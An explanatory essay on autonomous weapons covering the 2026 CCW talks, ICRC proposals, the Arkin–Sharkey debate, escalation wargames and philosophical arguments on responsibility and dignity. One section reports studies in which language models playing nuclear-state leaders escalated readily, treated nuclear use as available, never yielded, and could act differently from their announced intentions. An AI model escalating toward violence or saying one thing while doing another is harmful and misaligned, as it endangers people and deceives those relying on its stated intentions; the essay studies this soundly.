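The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether the instrument would be binding.

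States had long been unable to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, defines one as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The agreed version uses the words "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the group adopted it that the definition depends on capability, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On that reading, the definition covers Phalanx even when its crew keeps it in manual mode, and a state cannot exempt a drone by calling its autonomous mode a backup.

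The phrase "specific group of targets" appears to mark what falls outside the characterisation. The chair explained that it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the system chooses. For example, three launchers that analysts have watched leaving a depot would be a specific group, but "launchers on this road" would be a class. This distinction is close to the American one between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. However, it rests on the chair's explanation, and Turkey put on record that it regards the characterisation as merely descriptive.

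The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should provide this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission, for instance by learning during use, and that people can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself. These are largely the decisions a commander makes before launching a searching munition. In September, delegates described the agreed standard as "control and human judgment", but none of them described a duty to approve each strike. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise control and judgment directly or indirectly.

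Some provisions did not survive the final week. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | The agreed text, as delegates described it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the weapon | Operators and commanders must understand its capabilities and limits | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects, according to the chair |
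| Reliability and predictability | Required in the July 2026 draft | Removed, according to Brazil and Cuba |
| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Not recognised as a prohibition, according to Brazil |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders must give them due regard | Removed, according to Panama and Cuba |
| Modified weapons | States should review significant changes | Needs more work, according to France and the United States |

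The missing reliability requirement could have obliged a state to find out how often the launcher munition attacks civilian trucks in a district like the one it will search. The law of armed conflict still bans indiscriminate attacks, but a state can claim to obey that ban without producing any figure.

### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had urged states to keep the July draft intact and strengthen it. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for two additions. One would ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives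 by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships.

The restriction excludes civilian objects that become lawful targets only through their use. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries troops one day and ordinary passengers the next. A machine may recognise the bus correctly and still attack it when it is carrying ordinary passengers. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

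A missile launcher is a military objective by nature, so these rules would allow a munition to search for one. They would prohibit autonomous attacks on petrol stations and on soldiers, such as those whom quadcopters reportedly killed near Bakhmut. An army facing infantry assaults might object that the ban on targeting soldiers removes the weapon where it is most useful. The restriction to military objects governs only what a weapon is meant to attack, so a munition searching only for launchers can still hit a crane. This is why the ICRC also wanted the requirements on testing and reliability.

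### The mandate of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's review conference in November open negotiations on a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

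Anews reported that on 21 November the conference gave the experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Pollard told Parliament that the experts will also consider how existing law applies and whether states need to codify or develop it. Britain had previously thought existing law sufficient.

The United States argued in September that the experts needed more time on difficult legal points. It proposed a multi-year mandate, subgroups for technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and believes autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

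Supporters of a treaty reply that more discussion will not settle the questions that years of talks have left open. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law, and the differences between the American, British, Russian and Chinese positions give that concern some support. Singapore also hopes for binding rules but argues that a treaty would have little effect if the states with the most capable weapons did not join. Human Rights Watch proposed in 2021 that willing states write a treaty outside the current talks, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. South Korea and South Africa oppose moving the talks, although South Africa wants negotiations.

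A separate treaty could be stricter because no opponent could veto it, but it would not bind countries that refused to join and would influence them mostly through stigma. India asked the September meeting to avoid stigmatising these technologies, which suggests that at least one major military power takes stigma seriously.

Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quotes. A state can support negotiating an instrument without agreeing that it must be binding. The totals matter less inside the convention, because any one of its 128 parties can block the result in 2028.

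## Would delegation make targeting more accurate, faster or safer?

Russia believes that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, while campaigners for a treaty expect them to increase it. Both are predictions about results, so evidence could in principle show which is right. Evidence could likewise test the claims that automated forces will win because they are faster and that they will keep soldiers alive.

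### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually obey the law better than human soldiers, and so save civilians. His argument requires that soldiers often break the law, that they do so for reasons that do not affect machines, and that machines can learn to recognise lawful targets at least as well as people.

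He cites a 2006 survey by the Surgeon General's office of US soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging property needlessly. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

The survey shows that troops under strain can behave badly, but it does not measure how often they attack people or objects they should not, which the comparison requires. It also comes from a counterinsurgency. Arkin writes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that ethical robots are not a short-term option for such conflicts. He proposes them mainly for narrow situations in wars between states, so his evidence of human failings comes from a different kind of war.

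The comparison also depends on which humans the machine would replace. For the launcher beside the market road, the alternative to an autonomous munition is often a drone crew and a targeting staff far from the fighting. They don't fear for their lives, so a machine's lack of fear gives it no advantage over them. Arkin can answer that distance numbs people to killing and that drone crews have also committed abuses. But if detachment makes people careless, designers would have to find another way to build restraint into a machine that feels nothing.

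Fear and anger explain only some errors. Arkin cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew fitted new information to the attack they expected. By contrast, Ramos's reports all agreed when he mistakenly gave the order to fire in Afghanistan, though exhaustion may have contributed because his platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. At Minab the error came from an old database entry. A machine with the same inputs could have made both the Afghanistan and Minab mistakes. Software, which feels no stress, can also persist in a wrong answer, as the US Air Force program did with images from an unfamiliar angle.

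Arkin expects robots to hold fire when they are unsure, because they do not have to protect themselves. Robots can be set to hold fire in such cases, but someone has to choose that setting. A munition that cannot return is lost whether or not it strikes, so a commander with only a few has a reason to accept doubtful targets.

### Recognising a target and judging an attack

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, doubts that machines can learn the task at all. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) lists three things they lack. The first is sensors that can reliably separate civilians from fighters, or recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. The second is a definition of a civilian that programmers could encode, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions describes a civilian only as someone who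 is not a combatant. The third is the common sense to interpret what they detect. The Harpy munition, for instance, cannot distinguish a hostile radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argues that a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's actions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter.

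Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2012. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be impossible to compute, but in a text that the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018) put online, he granted that machines would gradually get better at it. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of language models' military decisions, reports that decision quality still drops substantially in urban scenarios, where fighters are difficult to identify. The best commercial models scored above 0.65 even in highly complex scenarios, while small models designed to run on limited hardware scored below 0.25 in all but the simplest. The small models' scores are more relevant to a drone that has lost its radio link, because it cannot use a large model in a data centre.

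A machine could also make fewer errors than soldiers on average and still do worse at the tasks that worry Sharkey. In this invented example, a machine and a group of soldiers each judge the same 1,000 encounters. In 100 of them, the enemy is wounded or surrendering, and an error means attacking him.

| Encounters | Machine's errors | Soldiers' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary ones | 45 | 135 |
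| 100 with wounded or surrendering enemies | 60 | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 105 | 145 |

The machine makes 40 fewer errors in total but attacks six times as many people who can no longer fight. Arkin lists recognizing such people among the unsolved problems and says that machines will surpass soldiers "not soon and not easily". He could avoid the problem by limiting machines to places where nobody is likely to surrender, such as an area with only uncrewed radars. That would make his claim more plausible, but it would then apply to much less of war.

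Sharkey separates an easy problem of avoiding excessive harm from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that hurt the fewest civilians, which he accepts software helps with. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. If a force uses munitions near a school with 200 children, good software might reduce the deaths from 200 to 50, but it cannot establish that the target was worth the deaths of 50 children. Arkin's prototype used a table for that judgement, and people had to fill it in.

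Sharkey also objects to the phrase "ethical robot". He compares such a robot to a thermostat that the law forces a negligent care-home owner to install. The thermostat keeps the residents warm, but the people who required it made the moral decision. If he is right, the test should compare people fighting with the machine to people fighting without it, and should include their choices of area, target and threshold.

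Arkin and Sharkey disagree more about policy than about current technology. Arkin supported a moratorium until machines meet international standards, but he considers a permanent ban premature. He argues that a robot that outperformed soldiers would save lives, and that there might even be a moral duty to use it. Sharkey wants a ban because he sees no evidence that such a robot is coming.

### More precise strikes, and more of them

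Even if Arkin's robot is possible, it might not reduce the total number of people harmed, which is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of people harmed per strike. If software halved that average but the force then struck three times as often, the total would rise by 50%.

| | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| More precise | 100 | 1 | 100 |
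| More precise and three times as many | 300 | 1 | 300 |

If harm per strike halves but the number of strikes triples, total harm to civilians rises by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). The benefit to civilians disappears once the number of strikes doubles.

Sharkey made a version of this argument about remotely piloted drones, writing that an "illusion of accuracy" was expanding the area in which states were willing to strike. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), he warned that autonomous weapons could extend legally questionable targeted killings further.

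Defenders can reply that extra strikes may end a war sooner. In the example, if the 300 strikes come from tripling the daily rate over the same period, the force would break even by finishing in two-thirds of the time. Precise strikes may also replace artillery fire that would have killed more people, in which case the first row of the table understates what would have happened without them. Both replies are reasonable, but each needs evidence from the particular war. Recent Israeli and American campaigns show that software can supply targets much faster than staffs once did, but not how many of the strikes would have happened without it.

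The law does not directly limit the total, since a commander judges proportionality one attack at a time, so all 300 strikes could be lawful. War on the Rocks describes a further check in British targeting doctrine, where a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser asks "should we?" In the article's hypothetical example, an enemy commander is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks, which killing him would probably end. Software that produces more lawful targets also produces more of these policy questions, which people need time to answer.

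### The claim that the faster side wins

Supporters of delegation often argue that democracies have no choice but to delegate. They predict that an adversary will let machines strike without human approval, that its decisions will therefore be faster, and that the faster side will win.

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One told the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". In a 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Fukuda wrote that the side with many autonomous systems and a faster observe–orient–decide–act loop will have an overwhelming advantage. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted in April 2026 that faster decisions give a force a structural advantage, but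 it wants Congress to require human involvement.

The British official's remark is about scruples, but an adversary without them may still keep a person in the loop to avoid hitting its own troops or wasting scarce missiles. Removing that person saves much time only where approval takes up a large share of the targeting cycle. A faster cycle helps only if the force understands the enemy correctly, as Osinga's reading of Boyd implies.

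The argument for delegation is convincing when seconds matter. An anti-tank rocket travelling at 300 metres a second crosses 150 metres in half a second, so a vehicle's automatic protection system cannot wait for its crew. Missile defence on ships and defence against automated cyberattacks face similar time limits. But armed forces already automate many of these defences, and the US directive exempts several kinds from senior review.

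Speed matters much less in a planned strike on a depot or a bridge, because the target will still be there in an hour and ten minutes of checking makes almost no difference to the attacker. Mobile launchers fall in between, because the chance to strike may last from minutes to hours. Fukuda's own classification weakens the general claim that humans are too slow to stay in the loop. He puts loitering munitions and smart decoys among the systems whose decisions are slow enough for humans to stay in the loop, and he expects such systems to be the most common on future battlefields.

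A lost radio link is a separate reason for autonomy, and Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it the strongest. A jammed drone must decide for itself or fail, even when there is time for a human to decide. The group points out that nobody can then stop a mistake. It proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious error but would do little to improve planned strikes, since an Israeli officer reportedly needed about 20 seconds just to confirm that a target was a man.

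Speed could also help the people who check targeting recommendations. The article in War on the Rocks accepts that a force has to match its adversaries but calls this only a starting point, because allies and voters support a force partly for its restraint. It suggests using AI to challenge the targeting staff's recommendations by looking for legal, ethical and strategic problems in each one. Nobody has shown that this works at 1,000 strikes a day, and the checking software might share the errors of the software it checks.

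### Keeping soldiers out of danger

Arkin and Americans for Responsible Innovation both cite reduced casualties among a force's own troops as a benefit of autonomous weapons. Much of this benefit comes from having nobody on board, which is also true of a remotely piloted drone. Autonomy adds to it where the pilot would have to sit close to the front, where a radio signal would reveal the pilot's position, or where too few pilots are available. The fair comparison is therefore with remotely operated machines, because a comparison with infantry overstates how many soldiers autonomy saves.

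Arkin adds that a robot can take risks to protect civilians. It can approach someone who might be armed and wait to see whether he has a weapon, where a soldier might shoot first. This is an attractive use, but a human operator with a working video link could have the robot do the same.

Lower risk to soldiers may also make leaders more willing to go to war. Arkin lists this among the objections to his proposal, and Sharkey fears rich countries fighting wars at no risk to their own forces. The objection also applies to remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles, so it is a weak argument against autonomy in particular. Still, the soldiers saved in each war would have to be weighed against any additional wars.

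### RAND's wargame

Automated forces might also start or widen a conflict that nobody wanted. In 2020 the American research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, which included a wargame on this danger. Human players represented China, the United States and American allies in East Asia. All had many autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them.

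In the moves Fukuda describes, Japan and the United States held an exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China merely watched. China then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China began submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with casualties.

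RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. It thought escalation was less likely when humans make the decisions and the forces in the field are mostly machines, as on the American and Japanese side. China had the reverse, with machines making the decisions and mostly humans in the field. However, the more cautious side lost the initiative, so the game gives some support to those who fear being slower.

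In Fukuda's account, misunderstanding contributed to the turning points more than speed did. The Americans could not interpret the blockade, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. The decision to sink the submarine was deliberate. China also began with more aggressive aims, and a single game cannot separate the effect of those aims from the effect of its machines. A more general article in War on the Rocks says that wargames are not predictive models and cannot produce statistically significant forecasts. RAND's game is more useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong than for estimating how likely they are.

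Simple arithmetic helps to separate speed from the other causes. If each side answers every attack with *k* times as much force, the force after *n* replies is

Fₙ = F₀ × kⁿ

where F₀ is the force of the first attack. With *k* at 1.2, ten replies multiply the force about six times. With *k* at 0.8, it shrinks to about a tenth. These results are the same at any speed, but at one reply a second the exchange is over in ten seconds, while at one an hour the two governments have ten hours to talk. Designers can make escalation less likely by programming weaker responses or a compulsory pause. Neither side will know the other's settings, though, and Sharkey argues that the outcome is unpredictable when machines with unknown programs meet.

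States could agree on some of these settings in advance. After a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution, the Center for a New American Security recommended that the United States take the lead in writing rules for how uncrewed vehicles avoid collisions with Chinese ones, according to Breaking Defense.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the heads of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They acted simultaneously, with options ranging from surrender to nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with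 a more violent one and notified only the player whose action it had changed.

The models did not treat nuclear weapons as taboo, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though models sometimes reduced the violence.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only 33 per cent of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 per cent. These percentages come from very few games. They are consistent with six wins in six and two in six for Claude, and none in four and six in eight for GPT-5.2. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed models' decisions, so 21 games are too few to show how a model generally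 behaves.

The design limits the conclusions in other ways. Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, which may have rewarded fighting on. The models played national leaders, a role that no state is known to have given them, and target-nomination software has a much narrower task. No humans played, so Payne's games cannot show that people would have done better. He cites a 2024 experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis.

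Other studies suggest that the problem is not confined to these three models. Stanford HAI describes a wargame in which all five language models tested showed some escalation. The only model trained without human feedback escalated the most, so training seems to matter. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which better reasoning did not remove the danger. These studies are a good reason not to let a language model control escalation, but they provide little evidence about whether a munition can tell a launcher from a crane.

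### Data that armed forces could publish

Most of these disputes persist because outsiders lack the figures.

| Dispute | Data that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Do machines obey the law better than people? | Error rates of both on the same cases, with wounded and surrendering people counted separately |
| Does precision reduce total harm? | The number of strikes and the verified harm from each, before and after a force adopts the software |
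| Does human approval lose battles? | The times of detection, approval and firing, and how many valid targets escaped during approval |
| Does autonomy save soldiers? | Casualties among units with autonomous and remotely operated weapons on similar missions |
| Do automated forces escalate? | Many repeated games with people and machines in the same roles, and records of real encounters |

Researchers can produce some evidence of the last kind without access to secrets. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. This design can isolate one cause, which RAND's single game could not. However, players in a game do not face a real war.

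Armed forces have understandable reasons to keep the other figures secret. An enemy who learns when a system fails can exploit the weakness. A record of known errors could also support a charge of recklessness after a bad strike. States also do not have to publish their legal reviews of new weapons, which depend on each state's good faith, according to a United Nations report that the ICRC reproduces. Some of the data may not exist, because a force that does not investigate civilian deaths has no verified count to release.

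Selective publication makes this question harder to answer. The US Air Force released DASH results that favoured its software, while the Pentagon has held back its report on Minab. A state could publish its strike total and the civilian harm it has verified without revealing how its sensors perform in bad weather, so the need to hide technical weaknesses does not justify withholding every figure.

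## Responsibility, dignity and moral judgement

Some objections to automated targeting would remain even if we had complete figures on errors, speed and casualties. Several philosophers argue that it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, however accurate it is. They say that nobody could be held responsible for the death, that we owe the victim a human decision, or that a machine cannot have a moral reason to kill. Others fear that killing at a machine's pace weakens the restraint of the people still involved.

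### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has identified the soldiers correctly, but may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the aircraft's attack.

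1. A force can fight justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers do not qualify. They may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and a weapon that learns will make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer does not qualify, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
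4. The machine does not qualify. To hold it responsible we would have to be able to punish it, and only a being that can suffer can receive punishment.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He writes that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, we treat them "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute.

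Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier. A child acts independently enough that the adults in charge do not fully control what happens, but understands too little to deserve full blame. Sparrow thinks an army that declared the commander responsible for everything the weapon does would risk punishing officers for acts they could not control.

His argument covers fewer weapons than the title suggests. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The gap in responsibility arises only when a weapon acts on beliefs and aims it has formed for itself. Neither Phalanx nor a munition that mistakes a crane for a launcher on the market road does this.

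### Must someone be to blame for every wrongful death?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the first premise by comparing a weapon to a bridge. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because a stronger bridge would have taken resources from better uses. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability a "tolerance level". For a weapon, this might be, for example, no more than one non-combatant killed for every 100 combatants. If the weapon met that standard, nobody would be to blame for the non-combatant deaths, though somebody might still owe compensation.

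People who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept its risks, but civilians in an enemy country neither benefit from an autonomous weapon nor accept its risks. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapon expose those civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little as technology allows. They compare it to a dam, which creates a new danger for the villagers below because it may burst, but leaves them better off if it prevents more drownings than it threatens to cause.

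Simpson and Müller do not think a lower death toll is enough to justify using autonomous weapons. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 deaths are likely. One policy cuts this to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million of those people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller agree that this policy is objectionable, and that a force must be able to justify its precautions to each person it endangers. They think autonomous weapons can meet this requirement, because civilians gain some safety even if the attacker's own soldiers gain more.

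That answer assumes every civilian's risk falls, which may not happen. Suppose an all-human force would expose each of 10,000 civilians in a district to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, or ten expected deaths. A searching munition would expose 9,800 of them to a 1 in 5,000 chance, but would expose the other 200, who drive large trucks, to a 1 in 100 chance. Expected deaths would fall to about four, but the drivers' risk would rise tenfold, so the munition would meet the standard only on average. Testers would have to report risks for each group that resembles a target, and no armed force is known to publish such figures. The standard is much easier to meet underwater or in air-to-air combat, which are among the settings Simpson and Müller consider most promising.

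### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and denies that commanders lack it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order the commander can give such that:

- with the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
- without the order, it would occur in none of them.

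A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets controls whether people there face the risk of its bombs, because without the order the drone would not be there. The commander does not control whether it bombs one particular column, since in a slightly different situation it would have bombed something else, or nothing.

To show that this is enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which of them dies, yet is plainly responsible. In another example, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the head of the team must explain why the risk was worth taking. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, which is less than being blameworthy.

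This reply is convincing for weapons that exist now. A commander who lets a munition search a market road for four hours has chosen that risk and can be asked to justify it. However, Himmelreich's argument addresses control but not knowledge. If nobody tells the commander that the munition attacks civilian trucks, the commander may have an excuse, and the fault lies with whoever had the test results. Sparrow can also object that the surrendering soldiers deserve someone who answers for the choice to kill them, and that Himmelreich has found only someone who answers for sending the aircraft.

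### Software as human decisions

*What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) argues that Sparrow's weapon cannot exist, because a weapon either is a moral agent or is not. If it is, it bears responsibility itself, and people might wrong it by switching it off. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who built and used it, so far as they should have known what it would do. Any remaining harm is a true accident, like any other equipment failure. For Robillard, targeting software is a set of human decisions, and it makes no moral difference whether a computer or an office full of workers carries them out.

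The two options may not cover every case, since children make real choices without bearing full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller accept that a killing by ten-year-olds that their parents could not have foreseen may leave nobody fully responsible. They deny that this happens with child soldiers, because the adults who arm and lead them know what will probably follow. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for what its abducted children did. This is a better answer to Sparrow than Robillard's. Handing lethal tools to something known to be unfit to use them is already wrong, so the answer works even if a weapon makes choices of some kind.

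A reader who commented on Robillard's post argued that even if responsibility always falls on someone, it may be spread across so many people that nobody can work out each one's share. Several people had handled the outdated record behind the Minab strike, and the weapon was a cruise missile that people had aimed. Poor records and divided duties can therefore make it hard to tell who is responsible even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

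Even software that only recommends targets can make responsibility hard to trace. In 2007, Sparrow described a pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the label was wrong. The answer depends on what the pilot could have checked. An officer with ten minutes and independent images has little excuse for wrongly approving a strike on a crane, but an officer with ten seconds and only the software's score has a better one, and more of the blame belongs to whoever designed the review.

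Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give victims' relatives someone to confront, and an officer who volunteered would have little reason to complain of unfair treatment. But people do not become guilty of an act by agreeing to take the blame for it. The arrangement would do the most good if the person who accepted responsibility could also refuse to deploy the weapon.

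### Blame, crimes and compensation

If a munition searching for launchers hits a crane truck and kills the driver, the question of who is responsible can be about morality, criminal law or the duties of states.

| Kind of responsibility | Who can bear it | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Anyone who contributed | They knew or should have known the risk, and could have acted differently |
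| Criminal liability | A person on trial | They committed a defined crime with the required state of mind |
| State responsibility | The state that used the munition | Its forces broke an international obligation |

A responsibility gap is most likely in criminal law. Many war crimes require intent, nobody intended to kill the driver, and lawyers disagree about when recklessness is enough. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine applies poorly to machines because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. According to *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), a machine cannot commit war crimes and "can only malfunction or make mistakes".

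A prosecutor would have to charge the commander or someone else for their own conduct, such as launching the munition while knowing that it would probably hit civilians. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) discusses the lawyer Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might help. One is innocent agency, a criminal law doctrine under which someone who sends an unwitting child to deliver poison is guilty of the poisoning. It would cover a commander who used a munition to kill civilians on purpose, but not one who was merely careless. Carelessness with artillery is also hard to prosecute as a war crime, so autonomy widens an existing gap in responsibility more than it creates a new one.

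A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapons they use, even if no individual is found guilty. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* notes that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants falls on the "Parties to the conflict", which normally means states. A state may also pay compensation without accepting legal liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655.

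Such a payment helps the families but would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for each death. Danaher describes elsewhere a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. In targeting, the obvious person to punish is the officer who pressed "approve". Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of cases in which legal and moral responsibility do not match, and the officer's could be one of them.

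### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that every killing deserves human attention because only a person can appreciate the weight of taking a life. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, argued that a weapon that determines when to use force reduces people to objects. It processes them as sensor data, and nobody considers whether there is an alternative to force. On this view, an algorithm that kills a lawful target without error still wrongs that person.

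Older weapons are a useful test of this claim, because most people already have a view about them.

| Weapon | Does a person consider the individual who dies? | Does a person decide to kill at about that time? |
|---|---|---|
| Sniper's rifle | Yes | Yes |
| Artillery barrage | No, usually only the place | Yes |
| Landmine | No | No |
| Munition that searches for people | No | No |

If dignity requires someone to consider each individual, artillery violates it almost every time, yet few people who oppose autonomous weapons would ban artillery. If dignity requires only that a person decides to kill at about the time of the killing, artillery meets the requirement, but the landmine and the munition do not. This version fits common opinion better, and Sparrow says that people who use mines leave it to accident who dies. But it needs a reason why timing matters so much. MacIntosh, who defends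 some uses of autonomous weapons, reports one reason: the moment before impact is the last chance to reconsider. People who launch a long-range missile without a recall signal also give up that chance.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) respond to Kevin Jon Heller, a lawyer who pointed out that soldiers sometimes fire into a place where an enemy may be hiding without knowing who is there. They reply that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a human being, and that a machine does not. This reply distinguishes autonomous weapons from artillery only if the machine counts as the killer. If the weapon is a tool, the killer is the commander who launched it, who understands what killing means as well as any gunner does.

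Sparrow makes the same concession in *Robots and respect*. He writes that the strongest version of the argument from respect depends on seeing the robot itself as doing the killing. Otherwise, whether its use is disrespectful depends on convention. Simpson and Müller think such conventions will change as robots become familiar. People once disliked self-service tills but got used to them, and soldiers no longer consider artillery more disrespectful than fighting face to face.

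If respect depends on convention, surveys are relevant evidence. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The survey measured support, not whether people would feel insulted by such a death, and it cannot show how attitudes will develop, but it suggests that the change Simpson and Müller predict has not happened yet.

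Two critics doubt that the word "dignity" adds much. Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, argued in 2016 that it makes no difference to the victims whether the weapon threatening them is autonomous. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that we can wrong people without their noticing, for example by mocking a corpse. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons can offend human dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and that their opponents should not rely on dignity alone. The comparison with artillery and mines supports her conclusion.

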